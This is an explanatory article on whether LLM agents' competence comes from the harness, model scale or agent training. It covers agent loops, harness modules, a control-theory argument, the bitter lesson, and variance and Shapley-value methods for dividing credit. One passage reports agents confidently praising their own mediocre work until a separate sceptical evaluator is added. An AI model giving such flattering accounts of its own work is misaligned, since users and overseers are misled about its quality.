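# Harness, model scale or training: what makes LLM agents capable

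## What an LLM agent consists of

An LLM agent is a program that works on a task by repeatedly calling a large language model (LLM) and carrying out the actions specified in the model's output. Such agents repair software, operate web browsers, search scientific literature and analyse data. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model coupled with a harness. The model is the LLM itself, whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed while the agent works. The harness is all the software around the model: prompts, tools, the control loop, the code that manages the model's input, and the rules for stopping.

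*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven agents, dates the phrase "harness engineering" to February 2026. Many papers still use "scaffold" to mean much the same as "harness". Benchmark designers also use the term "evaluation harness" for different software, which runs a finished agent on test tasks. To make an agent more competent, a team can rewrite the harness, switch to a larger model, or train a model on the kind of work that agents do. Researchers disagree about how much each contributes.

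### The agent loop

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, part of the documentation for the coding agent Claude Code, gives a worked example that starts with the request "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The harness first builds the model's input, which contains a system prompt (standing instructions about the model's role and rules), a description of each available tool, and the user's request. The model replies with text, a tool call, or both. A tool call is structured output that names a tool and supplies its arguments. The harness then runs the tool, since the model cannot run it itself.

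In the first turn, the model outputs a tool call to run the project's tests in the shell. The harness executes it, and three tests fail. The harness appends the output to the conversation and calls the model again with the longer input. The model then outputs a call to read auth.ts and its test file, and the harness returns their contents. In the third turn, the model outputs calls to edit auth.ts and rerun the tests, and all three pass. The model then reports the fix in plain text. Because that reply contains no tool call, the harness ends the loop.

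Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, write the same procedure as an algorithm, and they find it in OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source agent OpenCode as well as in Claude Code. Let Iₜ stand for everything the agent carries at step t, starting with the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the request. Leaving aside any shortening of the history, each step does two things:

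(Rₜ, Tₜ) = LLM(Iₜ)

Iₜ₊₁ = Iₜ ∪ {Rₜ} ∪ Eₜ

Here Rₜ is the model's response, Tₜ the set of tool calls it requests and Eₜ the results of executing them. The loop stops at the first step where Tₜ is empty. The model is a function of its input, so a file it read two steps ago can influence the next action only if the harness includes its contents, or some trace of them, in Iₜ.

The harness in Anthropic's example stopped because the model made no further request, without itself checking that the tests had passed. Some harnesses do check. Barbaste and colleagues found in the source code of Hermes, an open-source agent from Nous Research, that it rejects a final answer when the model has changed code without producing fresh evidence that the change works. Users can also set limits. Anthropic notes that a cap of two tool-using turns would have ended the example run before the edit, which would have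 left the tests failing even though the model was just as capable.

A trajectory is the full record of an agent's model outputs, tool calls and results on one task. Researchers usually score an agent by its pass rate, the share of tasks it solves, though agents with the same pass rate can have very different trajectories. The pass rate is listed as "% Resolved" on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problem reports from the code-hosting site GitHub. Its widely used Verified subset has 500 tasks, so each task is worth 0.2 percentage points.

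A trajectory can also become longer than the model's context window, the maximum amount of text the model can take in at one step, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). *SWE-Milestone* (2026), a benchmark of continuous software development, evaluated Claude models with windows of 200,000 tokens and OpenAI models with windows of 272,000. Claude Fable 5 accepts a million tokens. The usable limit is often lower because models reason less well as their input grows, which practitioners call context rot.

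### The usual modules

A module is one separable part of a harness. The basic loop derives from ReAct, a method that Shunyu Yao and colleagues published in 2022. In ReAct, the model alternates written reasoning with actions and reads the result of each action before continuing. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, examined 13 open-source coding agents and found that seven used a sequential ReAct loop as their main control structure.

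Three systems from 2023 helped make the other modules standard. In Reflexion, the agent wrote down what went wrong in a failed attempt and read the note before trying again. Generative Agents was a simulated town whose characters stored their observations as text, retrieved the relevant ones, drew broader conclusions from them and planned their days. Voyager played Minecraft and saved each successful program to a library of skills for later use. It improved at the game without any change to the weights of its model, GPT-4.

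**Planning.** A planning module keeps an explicit list of steps. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built one for *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*. Their harness instructs the model to write a plan before its first action, gives it a tool for revising the plan, and adds the current version to the input on later turns. A model without this module can still plan in its own reasoning, so, as Fan and colleagues point out, switching the module off tests the value of a stored plan and its reminders, not the value of planning in general.

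**Memory** preserves information beyond one session or one context window. Claude Code loads the user's file of project instructions and notes the model saved during earlier work. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of those notes enter a new session.

**Reflection.** A reflection module prompts the model to revisit its own work. In the open-source agent Aider, the harness checks each edit for code errors and failing tests and returns any problems to the model for another attempt, up to three times by default. Hermes makes a similar check once, when the model tries to finish.

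The **tool set** determines which actions the model can request. It may be a bare command line or include dedicated tools for reading, editing and searching files. Dedicated tools often enforce rules. In the harness of Fan and colleagues, the file tools block the model from overwriting a file it has not read, and a supported edit triggers an automatic search for errors. An experimenter who replaces these tools with a plain shell also removes these safeguards.

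The **context management** module selects what stays in the model's input as the history grows. Tirmazi and colleagues give the example of Codex repairing a TypeError, a common Python error, in main.py. The agent reads the file, patches it and runs the tests, whose long output pushes the history past the limit. The harness must then shrink the history, which is called compaction. If it keeps the decision about the patch but drops the test output, the model has no record of what failed. Dropping the original request would remove the goal from the model's input.

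Harnesses compact a conversation mainly by replacing old tool results with short stubs or by having the model write a summary to replace the older messages. Most deployed agents then continue from the shortened version, even though the full record remains on disk. Going back to the full record at every request would be expensive. For a session of 800,000 tokens, Tirmazi and colleagues put the price of one 100,000-token summary by Claude Fable 5 at $13, with a wait of about 26 minutes.

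### Minimal and full harnesses

An agent needs almost none of these components. mini-SWE-agent, from the Princeton and Stanford team behind SWE-bench, has an agent class of about 100 lines of Python and a single tool, the bash shell. Each command runs in a new process, so changing directory in one step doesn't affect the next. The harness appends every message to a list and sends the whole list to the model. According to the *mini-swe-agent* page on PyPI, the trajectory and the model's input are therefore the same, which makes the agent easy to inspect.

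Claude Code and OpenCode are full products. The table draws mainly on the source-code comparison by Barbaste and colleagues, which used a March 2026 snapshot of Claude Code and a July 2026 release of OpenCode.

| | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of code base | about 5,000 lines | over 500,000 lines | over 500,000 lines |
| Models | any vendor | Claude only | many vendors, with nine base prompts for different model families |
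| Tools | 1 | 43 | 17 |
| Several tool calls at once | no | yes, for tools that only read | yes, without a cap |
| When the history grows too long | no compaction | compresses large tool outputs, then summarises | can prune old tool outputs; summarises |
| Repeated or malformed actions | stops after a set number of malformed replies | no automatic detection | asks the user after three identical calls |
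| Subagents (helpers with their own context) | no | yes | yes |

Claude Code also has permission rules for risky commands, snapshots that let the user undo file changes, and a mode in which the model explores and proposes a plan without editing source files. Much of the extra code in such products has little to do with solving the task. Roughly three-fifths of OpenCode's source, excluding tests, is its terminal, web and desktop interfaces and its developer kit. Lines of code are therefore a poor measure of how much a harness helps the model.

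mini-SWE-agent is a 100-line harness designed as a baseline centred on the model. SWE-bench uses it to run every model on its "Bash Only" leaderboard, which makes the models easier to compare because they all share the same harness. Even this small harness supplies a prompt, an action format and limits on steps and cost.

### Three accounts of competence

One view is that agents are capable mainly because of the harness. The harness determines what the model sees and which tools it can use, and a good one also catches mistakes that would otherwise ruin a long task. Guo and colleagues lean towards this view, though they ultimately attribute performance to the combination of model and harness. People who hold this view expect the same model to perform very differently in different harnesses, and they regard harness design as a central part of building an agent.

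Others credit scale, meaning the size of the model and the compute and data used in its general pre-training. Larger models predict text better, and as a result they reason and write code better. On this view, a large model needs little more than a shell and a loop to work as an agent. The history of mini-SWE-agent partly fits this view. When its developers built its predecessor, SWE-agent, in 2024, they heavily emphasized special tools and interfaces. A year later they concluded that more capable models no longer needed much of this, although the models could have become more capable without becoming larger.

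The third candidate is agent training, which changes the model's weights using data or rewards from multi-step tool use. A developer might fine-tune a model on recorded trajectories, or let it attempt tasks in a working software environment and reinforce the attempts that succeed. The model then learns, for example, to run the tests after an edit or recover from a failed command. Earlier agents relied on instructions and modules for these behaviors. A model with this training could outperform a larger one without it, even in a very simple harness.

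These accounts are compatible, and most researchers would accept part of each. It is difficult to measure how much each factor contributes because the factors rarely change one at a time. A new model usually differs from its predecessor in size, pre-training data and agent training together, and commercial laboratories seldom publish the details. A higher pass rate in an unchanged harness therefore shows that the new model is better, but not whether scale or agent training was responsible.

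Developers also train models to suit their own harnesses. According to *SWE-Milestone*, OpenAI trained its Codex models to work across several context windows by summarising a session and continuing in a fresh window, and the Codex harness starts this compaction when the window is about 90% full. That training would be useless in mini-SWE-agent, which never compacts. If a model does poorly in a different harness, that harness could be weak or just unfamiliar to the model.

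Developers also fit the harness to the model. OpenAI maintains separate Codex prompts for separate model generations and can update them from its servers without releasing new software. The prompt for GPT-5.2 told the model not to commit code to the project's history unless asked, and not to repair unrelated bugs. The prompts for the GPT-5.6 family contain neither rule. Barbaste and colleagues infer that newer models have internalised the rules, but this is a guess, because they read the prompts and did not test the models. If they are right, part of the agent's behaviour moved from the harness into the weights between releases.

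Research on agent behaviour has the same problem. Rombaut cites a study that compared trajectories from the agent OpenHands running Claude 3.5 Sonnet with those from another agent, Prometheus, running DeepSeek-V3. Any difference between them could come from the harness, the model or the combination. Using the same model in both agents would still not show which part of the harness mattered, because two complete harnesses typically differ in planning, tools and context management at once. A harness may also have no fixed contribution to measure, since it might help one model and hurt another, which statisticians call an interaction.

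## Arguments from principle for the harness, for scale and for training

Because the factors are hard to separate in practice, researchers also argue from general principles about how agents work and how AI has progressed. These arguments can't establish how many percentage points each factor adds, but they lead to predictions that experiments can check.

### The harness as a controller

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, base their argument on control theory, the study of systems that use feedback to stay near a target. A heater that runs for ten minutes every hour is an open-loop system, because the temperature of the room has no effect on it. A thermostat closes the loop by switching the heater on or off according to the temperature. In their account, the model is like the heater and the harness is like the thermostat.

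Let sₜ be the agent's full state at step t, meaning its context window and any stored memory. Each step then has two parts:

aₜ ~ π_θ(· | c(sₜ))

sₜ₊₁ = C_H(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

Here π_θ is the model, treated as a policy: a rule that assigns probabilities to possible actions. The function c builds the model's input, oₜ is the result that comes back from the environment, and C_H is the rule by which harness H updates the state. Because the model receives only c(sₜ) and never sₜ itself, Zhang and colleagues conclude that adaptation, error recovery and coherence over long tasks are properties of C_H and not of the model. They assign three quantities to the harness:

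- Stability concerns progress. Let V(sₜ) be the distance between the current state and the states consistent with the goal. A run is stable if E[V(sₜ₊₁) | sₜ] ≤ V(sₜ) at every step, so that the agent never expects to end up further from its goal. An agent that misreads an error and then edits one unrelated file after another is unstable.
- Context drift is δₜ = D_KL(pₜ ‖ p₀), where pₜ describes the content of the context window at step t as a distribution of embeddings (numerical representations of text). D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution departs from another. Zhang and colleagues read fast drift as a sign that the context is losing information relevant to the task.
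- Control lag is τ = t_c − t_d, the number of steps between the harness detecting a problem and a corrective signal reaching the model. If the harness detects a failed command at step 10 and the model learns of it at step 14, the model has spent four steps acting on a false picture.

They derive the Binding Constraint Thesis from this account. B(M, H) is the benchmark score of model M in harness H. HV is the variance of that score across harnesses with the model fixed, and MV is its variance across models with the harness fixed. The thesis is that HV is often comparable to or larger than MV on long tasks and among frontier models of similar strength. It does not cover short tasks, because drift and lag have no time to build up, or comparisons in which one model is far stronger than the others. Huxiu's *YC最新判断：Harness比模型更重要* (2026) gives an example of such a gap between models. On the public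 tasks of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive games, the harness Prime Agent scored 95.5% with Claude Opus 5 and 25.7% with the model Terra.

Restricting the thesis to similar models makes it easier to satisfy, because choosing models with nearly equal scores keeps MV small from the start, while nothing limits how much the harnesses may differ. An experimenter could make HV as large as desired by including one very poor harness. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that "comparable" has no settled definition and that HV depends on which harnesses one samples. They would still count the thesis as refuted if an experiment that ran every model in every harness on long tasks found that MV was larger than HV on average. In their own three-by-three experiment, HV was larger.

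Others hold the harness view more loosely. According to Huxiu, the startup accelerator Y Combinator ran a session in September 2026 titled "Why the Harness Matters More Than the Model". TechTalks' *Why the future of agentic AI is all about the harness* (2026) describes a UC Berkeley paper that names "system scaling", which means improving everything around the model, as the next bottleneck.

### Does recovery belong to the harness?

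The premise of the control argument is correct: a model that receives no feedback can't correct its mistakes. But it doesn't follow that recovery is a property of the harness. The definition of stability already involves the model, as one can see by writing out the expected distance as a sum over possible actions:

E[V(sₜ₊₁) | sₜ] = Σₐ π_θ(a | c(sₜ)) · E[V(C_H(sₜ, a, oₜ)) | sₜ, a]

The first factor in each term is the model's probability of choosing action a. A model that chooses useful actions more often lowers the sum and can make an unstable run stable even if the harness stays the same, so stability depends on both the model and the harness.

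Drift has the same problem, since the context is full of the model's own output, often including the summaries that replace older messages. Drift also rises when an agent opens the right file, because the context then differs from how it began. Control lag is a property of the harness, but only because it is defined to end when the correction reaches the model. In the basic agent loop, an error message reaches the model at the next call, so the lag is about as short as it can be, and what happens next depends on the model.

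Zhang and colleagues make a stronger, testable claim that the response to a problem "does not improve when the model is upgraded". Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) contains evidence against it. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web searches, Anthropic gave three models the same compaction setup, in which the model summarises its own history. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% whatever its compaction budget, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. The newer models may also be better at searching, so the gap doesn't measure skill at summarising alone. But extra budget helped Opus 4.5 and not Sonnet, so the value of this part of the harness depended on the model.

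Models also seem able to learn to recover from errors. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pre-training. After a failed test, the base version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B made a valid new edit 32% of the time and the post-trained version 64%. For MiMo-V2.5, the figures were 28% and 57%. Qin and colleagues treat the comparison as descriptive because the base models ran in an adapted version of the harness. A cleaner test would be to upgrade the model in an unchanged harness and measure what Zhang and colleagues call the recovery rate, which is how often an agent gets back to useful work within a given number of steps after an error.

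Two of the engineering reports that Zhang and colleagues cite in their favour fit this reading better than their own. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a harness that reports a crashed container (the isolated environment where code runs) to the model as a tool error, and the model then decides whether to retry. Zunic's *The Bitter Lesson of Agent Harnesses* describes a harness that leaves more to the model. Zunic's company, Browser Use, had built separate watchdog services to catch ten kinds of Chrome tab crash. It replaced them with a harness of about 600 lines that gives the model direct control of Chrome and lets it edit the harness's helper code. The model read the crash errors, attached itself to a fresh tab and tried again. When it found no function for uploading files, it wrote one. This is a company's account of its own product, without a measured comparison, but it shows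 that a model can take over recovery work once it receives the error messages.

Verification is a better argument for the harness. Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic found that agents confidently praised their own mediocre work, and that tuning a separate evaluator to be sceptical was much easier than making the original agent self-critical. A single agent running Opus 4.5, asked to build a program for making video games, produced one whose games ignored the player's input. The same model in a harness with a planner and an evaluator produced a playable game, but cost more than 20 times as much. With Opus 4.6, the evaluator became unnecessary on tasks the model could already do reliably, but it still helped on harder ones.

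Zhang and colleagues argue against the idea that better models will manage themselves. They point out that Claude Code's developers have redesigned harness components instead of removing them, and that improving the harness still raises the scores of frontier models. This is good evidence that harnesses still matter, but it doesn't establish that recovery and checking belong in the harness. The control argument proves that an agent needs a feedback channel, but if every serious harness returns test results to the model, that channel explains none of the difference between harnesses' scores.

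### The bitter lesson

The case for scale draws on the history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that general methods that use computation have far outperformed methods built on human knowledge. He attributes this to the falling cost of computation. Researchers design their systems as if the available computing power were fixed, which would make adding human knowledge one of the few ways to improve them. But far more computing power becomes available over a period slightly longer than a typical project.

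Sutton argues that when researchers build knowledge into their systems, it always helps in the short term but eventually plateaus and even holds back progress. In his account, breakthroughs then come from the opposite approach, scaling up computation through search and learning. In chess, the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. Go followed the same pattern about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook hand-built models of words and the vocal tract, and in computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

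Martin (2025), the developer of an open-source research agent, applies the lesson to harnesses. His first version, from late 2024, used one model call to divide a report into sections and others to research and write the sections in parallel. It avoided tool calls, which were unreliable at the time. Within months models had become much better at calling tools, but the fixed workflow couldn't take advantage of this. Martin then let the model plan its own research, but the reports remained disjointed because different subagents still wrote each section. The agent reached the top ten on a research benchmark, with a score of 43.5, only after he moved all the writing into one final step. Drawing on a talk by Hyung Won Chung of OpenAI, he recommends adding the structure that current models need and removing it later.

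Raykar (2025) sees the same trend in Codex, whose system prompt shrank from about 300 lines to about 100 with the release of GPT-5 Codex. *SimpleEvol* (2026), on agents that design algorithms, argues that a less prescriptive framework lets model improvements show up more directly in the results.

The bitter lesson supports larger models in particular less strongly than its supporters sometimes suggest, because Sutton's two general methods are search and learning. Pre-training a larger model is learning, but so is reinforcement learning on agent tasks, and the better tool calling that made Martin's workflow obsolete could have come from either. The lesson might even favour harnesses, if a program designs them instead of a person. *ReCreate* (2026) argues this using five open-source agents that all ran GPT-4o on 300 software problems. The best agent solved 147 problems, but 184 were solved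 by at least one of the five. *ReCreate* attributes the gap to the limits of human-designed harnesses. Some of it must be luck, since five runs of a single agent would also solve more problems between them than one run does.

Also, not all harness code contains the kind of knowledge Sutton objected to. He criticized "building in how we think we think", which describes a compulsory planning stage but not a shell, a test runner or a permission check. These connect the model to the world and restrict what it can do there.

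The lesson is also hard to refute at any one time, because Sutton grants that built-in knowledge helps in the short term. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) considers whether a capable enough model could construct useful procedures for itself, and finds that procedures supplied by developers still matter with GPT-5.6 Sol. A supporter of the lesson can answer that a later model won't need them. Stronger evidence against the lesson would be a hand-written procedure whose benefit stayed the same or grew over several generations of models trained with increasing computation.

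### Learning to act by acting

The argument for agent training is that ordinary text leaves out much of the process an agent has to learn. *daVinci-Dev* (2026), which trains models for software engineering, gives the example of a pull request, a proposed change to a project on GitHub. The record shows which files the programmer changed, but not how the programmer found them, what else they read first, or how failing tests led them to revise the code. An agent has to produce these missing steps, choosing each action based on the previous results. A model that has mostly seen finished work has had little practice at this, and even less at recovering from errors, because the errors rarely appear in the published version.

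Sang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Pipelines* that recorded behaviour is only observational, since a log of screenshots and clicks shows what people tend to do in a given situation. An agent needs to predict the effects of its own actions, including actions that people seldom take. They write this as P(sₜ₊₁, ρₜ | do(aₜ), sₜ), where ρₜ is the reward and "do" marks an action the agent performs. Human experts could write out complete demonstrations, but this is prohibitively expensive for long tasks, whereas reinforcement learning needs only a reward for the outcome.

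Several teams that train agents share this view. Su, Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba (2025) argue in *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* that general-purpose models start post-training without any tendency to act, so post-training has to teach both the skills and the desired behaviour at once. *REDSearcher* (2026) likewise says that pre-training supplies knowledge and reasoning but no experience of interacting with an environment.

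Sang and colleagues expect planning, tool use and memory to move from the harness into the weights. They define the resulting "model-native" agent by the equation π_agent ≡ π_θ, which means that the agent's policy is the model's policy. Taken literally, the equation leaves out the harness, which is the opposite of the mistake in the control argument. Even a model with extensive agent training acts on c(sₜ), which a harness has to build.

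The premise about missing data is only partly true. Zunic credits his agent's skill with browser crashes partly to the thousands of discussions of Chrome crashes that its model was trained on. Qin and colleagues tested the premise more directly by running checkpoints of a 30-billion-parameter model on SWE-bench Verified during pre-training. Before the model was trained on any agent trajectories, it solved 10.15% of the tasks when given three opening steps from another model's trajectory. Continued training on general data alone had raised its pass rate by 2.23 points in the last third of the first stage, which is some support for scale. At 10.15%, 97% of the model's tool calls were valid, but only 36% of its attempts produced a patch that could be applied to the code. After a stage that included trajectories, 64% did, and the pass rate reached 27.30%. That stage also extended the training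 context from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, so the improvement can't be attributed to the trajectories alone.

Other findings complicate the claim that acting is a separate skill. *ZGCM-1* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on agent data alone made a model worse at interacting, and that mixing in general instruction data gave much better results. *LIMI* (2025) argues that a few carefully chosen demonstrations can work better than a large set. If so, pre-training may already supply much of the ability, and the demonstrations mainly bring it out. The argument for agent training would be seriously weakened if a model scaled up without training on trajectories matched an agent-trained model in the same simple harness.

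What a model learns by acting also depends on the harness it acted in. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) collected over a million trajectories from more than ten harnesses, including Codex, Claude Code and OpenHands, because trajectories from a single harness transfer poorly to others.

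## How experiments divide the credit between model and harness

Experimenters separate the contributions of model and harness with a factorial grid, in which every model runs in every harness on the same tasks. The grid shows how one model's scores vary across harnesses and how scores in one harness vary across models. Running each pairing several times shows how much scores vary between identical runs.

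### Splitting the variance

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, a study of agents on medical tasks, write the score of model m in harness h on run r as a sum:

y_mhr = μ + α_m + β_h + γ_mh + ε_mhr

μ is the average over the whole grid. The model effect α_m is model m's average minus μ, and β_h is the same for harness h. The interaction γ_mh is what remains of a pairing's average after subtracting μ and both effects, so it is positive when a harness suits a model unusually well. The last term is rerun noise, the difference between a single run and the average of its pairing. If every pairing has the same number of runs, the squared terms add up to the total variation, so each can be stated as a share of it.

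The effect of a harness can depend heavily on the model. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus ran three models in two harnesses on SWE-bench Verified. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks in nano-agent, a minimal harness, but 34.9% in R2E-Gym, which has more features. DeepSWE-preview, whose developers trained it in R2E-Gym, solved 31.4% in nano-agent and 34.4% in R2E-Gym.

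Zhang and colleagues built their three-by-three grid to test the Binding Constraint Thesis. The minimal harness kept the whole history, described its tools at length and never retried a failed tool call. The improved harness compressed the history, offered fewer tools and retried after temporary failures. The full harness also ran self-checks, detected repeated actions and could return to an earlier state. Each pairing of model and harness attempted the same 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks twice. The table gives the average pass rates in per cent and the variances in squared percentage points.

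| | Minimal | Improved | Full | Average | Variance across harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 57.2 | 13.72 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 59.0 | 12.17 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 58.2 | 29.56 |
| Variance across models | 1.72 | 1.17 | 4.22 | | |

GLM-5.1 averages 58.2 across the three harnesses, and its scores lie 5.7 below, 1.7 below and 7.3 above that average. The mean of the squared distances, 29.56, is its variance across harnesses. Averaging this variance over the three models gives a harness variance of 18.48. The same calculation across models within each harness gives an average model variance of 2.37, so the harness variance is 7.8 times as large. The typical spreads, which are the square roots of these variances, differ by less, at about 4.3 points across harnesses and 1.5 across models.

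Wang and colleagues prove that both averages include the interaction in any balanced grid. A harness that suits one model unusually well raises both the model's variance along its row and the harness's variance down its column. Separating the terms gives 16.67 for the harness alone, 0.56 for the model alone and 1.81 for the interaction. The harness accounts for 88% of the variation among the nine averages, the model for 3% and the interaction for 9%. Without the interaction, the ratio of harness to model variance would be about 30 instead of 7.8.

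### How the choice of models drives the ratio

Zhang and colleagues kept the model variance low by picking three models with almost equal scores on a coding leaderboard (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6). If they had added a fourth model that scored 20 points below the average in each harness (33.2, 38.0 and 43.2), the average model variance would have risen from 2.37 to 76.8, while the average harness variance would have fallen only from 18.48 to 18.0. The ratio of harness variance to model variance would have dropped from 7.8 to about 0.23, and the experiment would have seemed to show that the model matters far more than the harness. Yet moving from the minimal to the full harness would still have added 10 points on average.

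The ratio also depends on which harnesses are included. Without the minimal harness, it drops to 3.3 in the original grid. Because a ratio of variances is specific to the models and harnesses tested, the gains in points are easier to apply to other comparisons. In this grid, changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, and changing the model within a harness moved it by 2.5 to 5.

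With real models, too, whether the harness or the model matters more can depend on which models are included. Wang and colleagues ran five open-weight models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each. Averaged over four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variance, the harness for 12%, the interaction between them for 12% and rerun noise for 18%. On questions about long patient histories, the harness accounted for 0.64 times as much variance as the model when all five models were included, but 1.45 times as much with only the three that the study features most.

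*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) gives the lowest estimate for the harness, 1.5% of the explained variance in scientific tasks, and attributes 41.4% to the base model. The 41.4% is the share for a model's reasoning ability, estimated from separate test questions. The study compared three very different models, from GPT-4o, released in 2024, to Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only two harnesses, a ReAct loop and a similar loop with structured tool calls. This design made a small harness share likely, so the result shows that switching between two simple loops changes little, but it doesn't contradict the grid of closely matched models.

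For someone who wants to rank models, the harness effect is harmless by itself. A harness that adds ten points to every model leaves their order unchanged, whereas an interaction can reverse it. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, express this as the reliability of a ranking:

R = σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_MT/n_T + σ²_MH/n_H + σ²_e/(n_T·n_H))

σ²_M is the variance of lasting differences between models, σ²_MT is the variance of the interaction between model and task, σ²_MH is the variance of the interaction between model and harness, and σ²_e is the variance of everything left over. The ranking uses n_T tasks and n_H harnesses. Adding tasks shrinks two of the three noise terms, but only adding harnesses shrinks the third, σ²_MH/n_H.

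Across 22 benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues estimated the reliability of rankings at 0.94 to 0.99 for complete agents but only 0.15 to 0.84 for the models inside them. Adding similar tasks, even without limit, would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10. The estimates of the interaction between model and harness are rough, because most of the benchmarks whose design they describe in detail had only two harnesses.

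Testing every model with every harness is expensive, and public leaderboards lack results for many pairings. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) uses the available results to estimate a separate ability for each model and each harness. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, its estimates of model ability correlated at 0.974 with those from a single fixed harness. But the average model had run in only about three harnesses, including the fixed one, so close agreement was to be expected.

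### Removing, adding and averaging modules

To find out which module produced a gain, an experimenter can remove one module from the full agent or add one to a bare agent. The two methods can disagree even without any noise. For example, a hypothetical agent might solve 40% of its tasks with neither planning nor memory, 50% with planning alone, 42% with memory alone and 49% with both. Adding memory to the bare agent raises its score by 2 points, but removing memory from the full agent also raises its score, by 1 point.

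Adding memory to the bare agent raises the pass rate by 2 points, but removing it from the full agent also raises the rate, from 49% to 50%. Memory is slightly harmful when combined with planning, perhaps because both put the same information into the context. Planning adds 10 points to the bare agent but only 7 to an agent that already has memory.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s for dividing the proceeds of cooperation, averages a module's contribution over every order in which the modules could be added. With two modules there are two orders. Planning gets (10 + 7)/2 = 8.5 points, and memory gets (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. Together they make 9, which is exactly the gap between the bare agent and the full one. For a set N of n modules, the formula is:

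φᵢ = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here v(S) is the pass rate with the modules in S, so the second bracket is the change in pass rate when module i is added to them. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the modules in which exactly those in S come before i.

The average is fair to each module, but it can mislead a developer deciding whether to delete one from the finished agent. Memory's Shapley value of 0.5 suggests keeping it, although deleting it would gain a point.

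In *Who's the MVP?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) introduced CapaBench, which they present as the first use of Shapley values on the modules of an LLM agent. They divide an agent into planning, reasoning, action and reflection modules. Each module is always present and is run by either a small default model, Llama 3 8B, or the model under test, and they test all 16 combinations. CapaBench therefore measures what a better model adds in each role. Yang and colleagues found a low value for reflection on most kinds of task, which means that better-written reflections helped little, but doesn't show that the agent would do as well without reflecting.

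An expanded version, *Attribution-Based Analysis and Optimization of Modular Agentic Workflows* (2026), covers nine models and more than 1,500 tasks. In its algebra results, the effect of switching planning to Claude 3.5 Sonnet depended on which other modules Claude already ran. Switching only planning lowered the pass rate from 21.6% to 18.4%, but when Claude already ran reasoning and action, switching planning as well raised it from 69.6% to 78.0%. Averaged over all orders in which the modules can be switched, the planning upgrade adds about 2 points.

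Later work applies the method to smaller parts. *AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) assigns credit to an agent's individual tools, and *SkillShapley* (2026) to single steps of a written procedure. Each additional part doubles the number of combinations, so Horovicz tests only a random sample.

In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 subsets of five modules. With Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, tool use had a Shapley value of +0.177 in F1, a score from 0 to 1 for overlap with the correct answer. Planning had a value of −0.029, with a 95% interval from −0.055 to −0.003. However, the planning module was only an instruction to split the task into sub-goals, and the agent had at most four steps, which left little to plan, so the result is weak evidence about long tasks.

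Adding a module also makes the model's input longer, which could change the result regardless of the added text's content. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, control for this with a placebo. On simulated customer-service tasks, they gave some agents a prewritten plan for the task and others the same number of shuffled words from the company's policy. The plan raised the pass rate by 7.17 points over the placebo, with a 90% interval from 1.15 to 13.36, so the gain came from the content. But these agents were given a good plan, so the result doesn't show how much they would gain from writing their own.

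### Rerun noise and statistical power

A difference between two agents means little unless it exceeds the difference between two runs of the same agent. Bjarnason and colleagues measured the variation between runs by testing each combination of model, harness and temperature (the setting that controls how randomly the model picks its next token) ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Across the 12 combinations, the gap between the best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points.

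Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes the output deterministic, didn't remove the spread. Small differences in how the hardware rounds and groups calculations can still change a token. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B had to add a method to a class in the web framework Django. The two outputs were identical for 93 tokens, then the first continued with "Let me search" and the second with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put the patch in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

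Statistical power is the chance that an experiment will detect a real difference of a given size. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the number of runs each agent needs is roughly:

n ≈ 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

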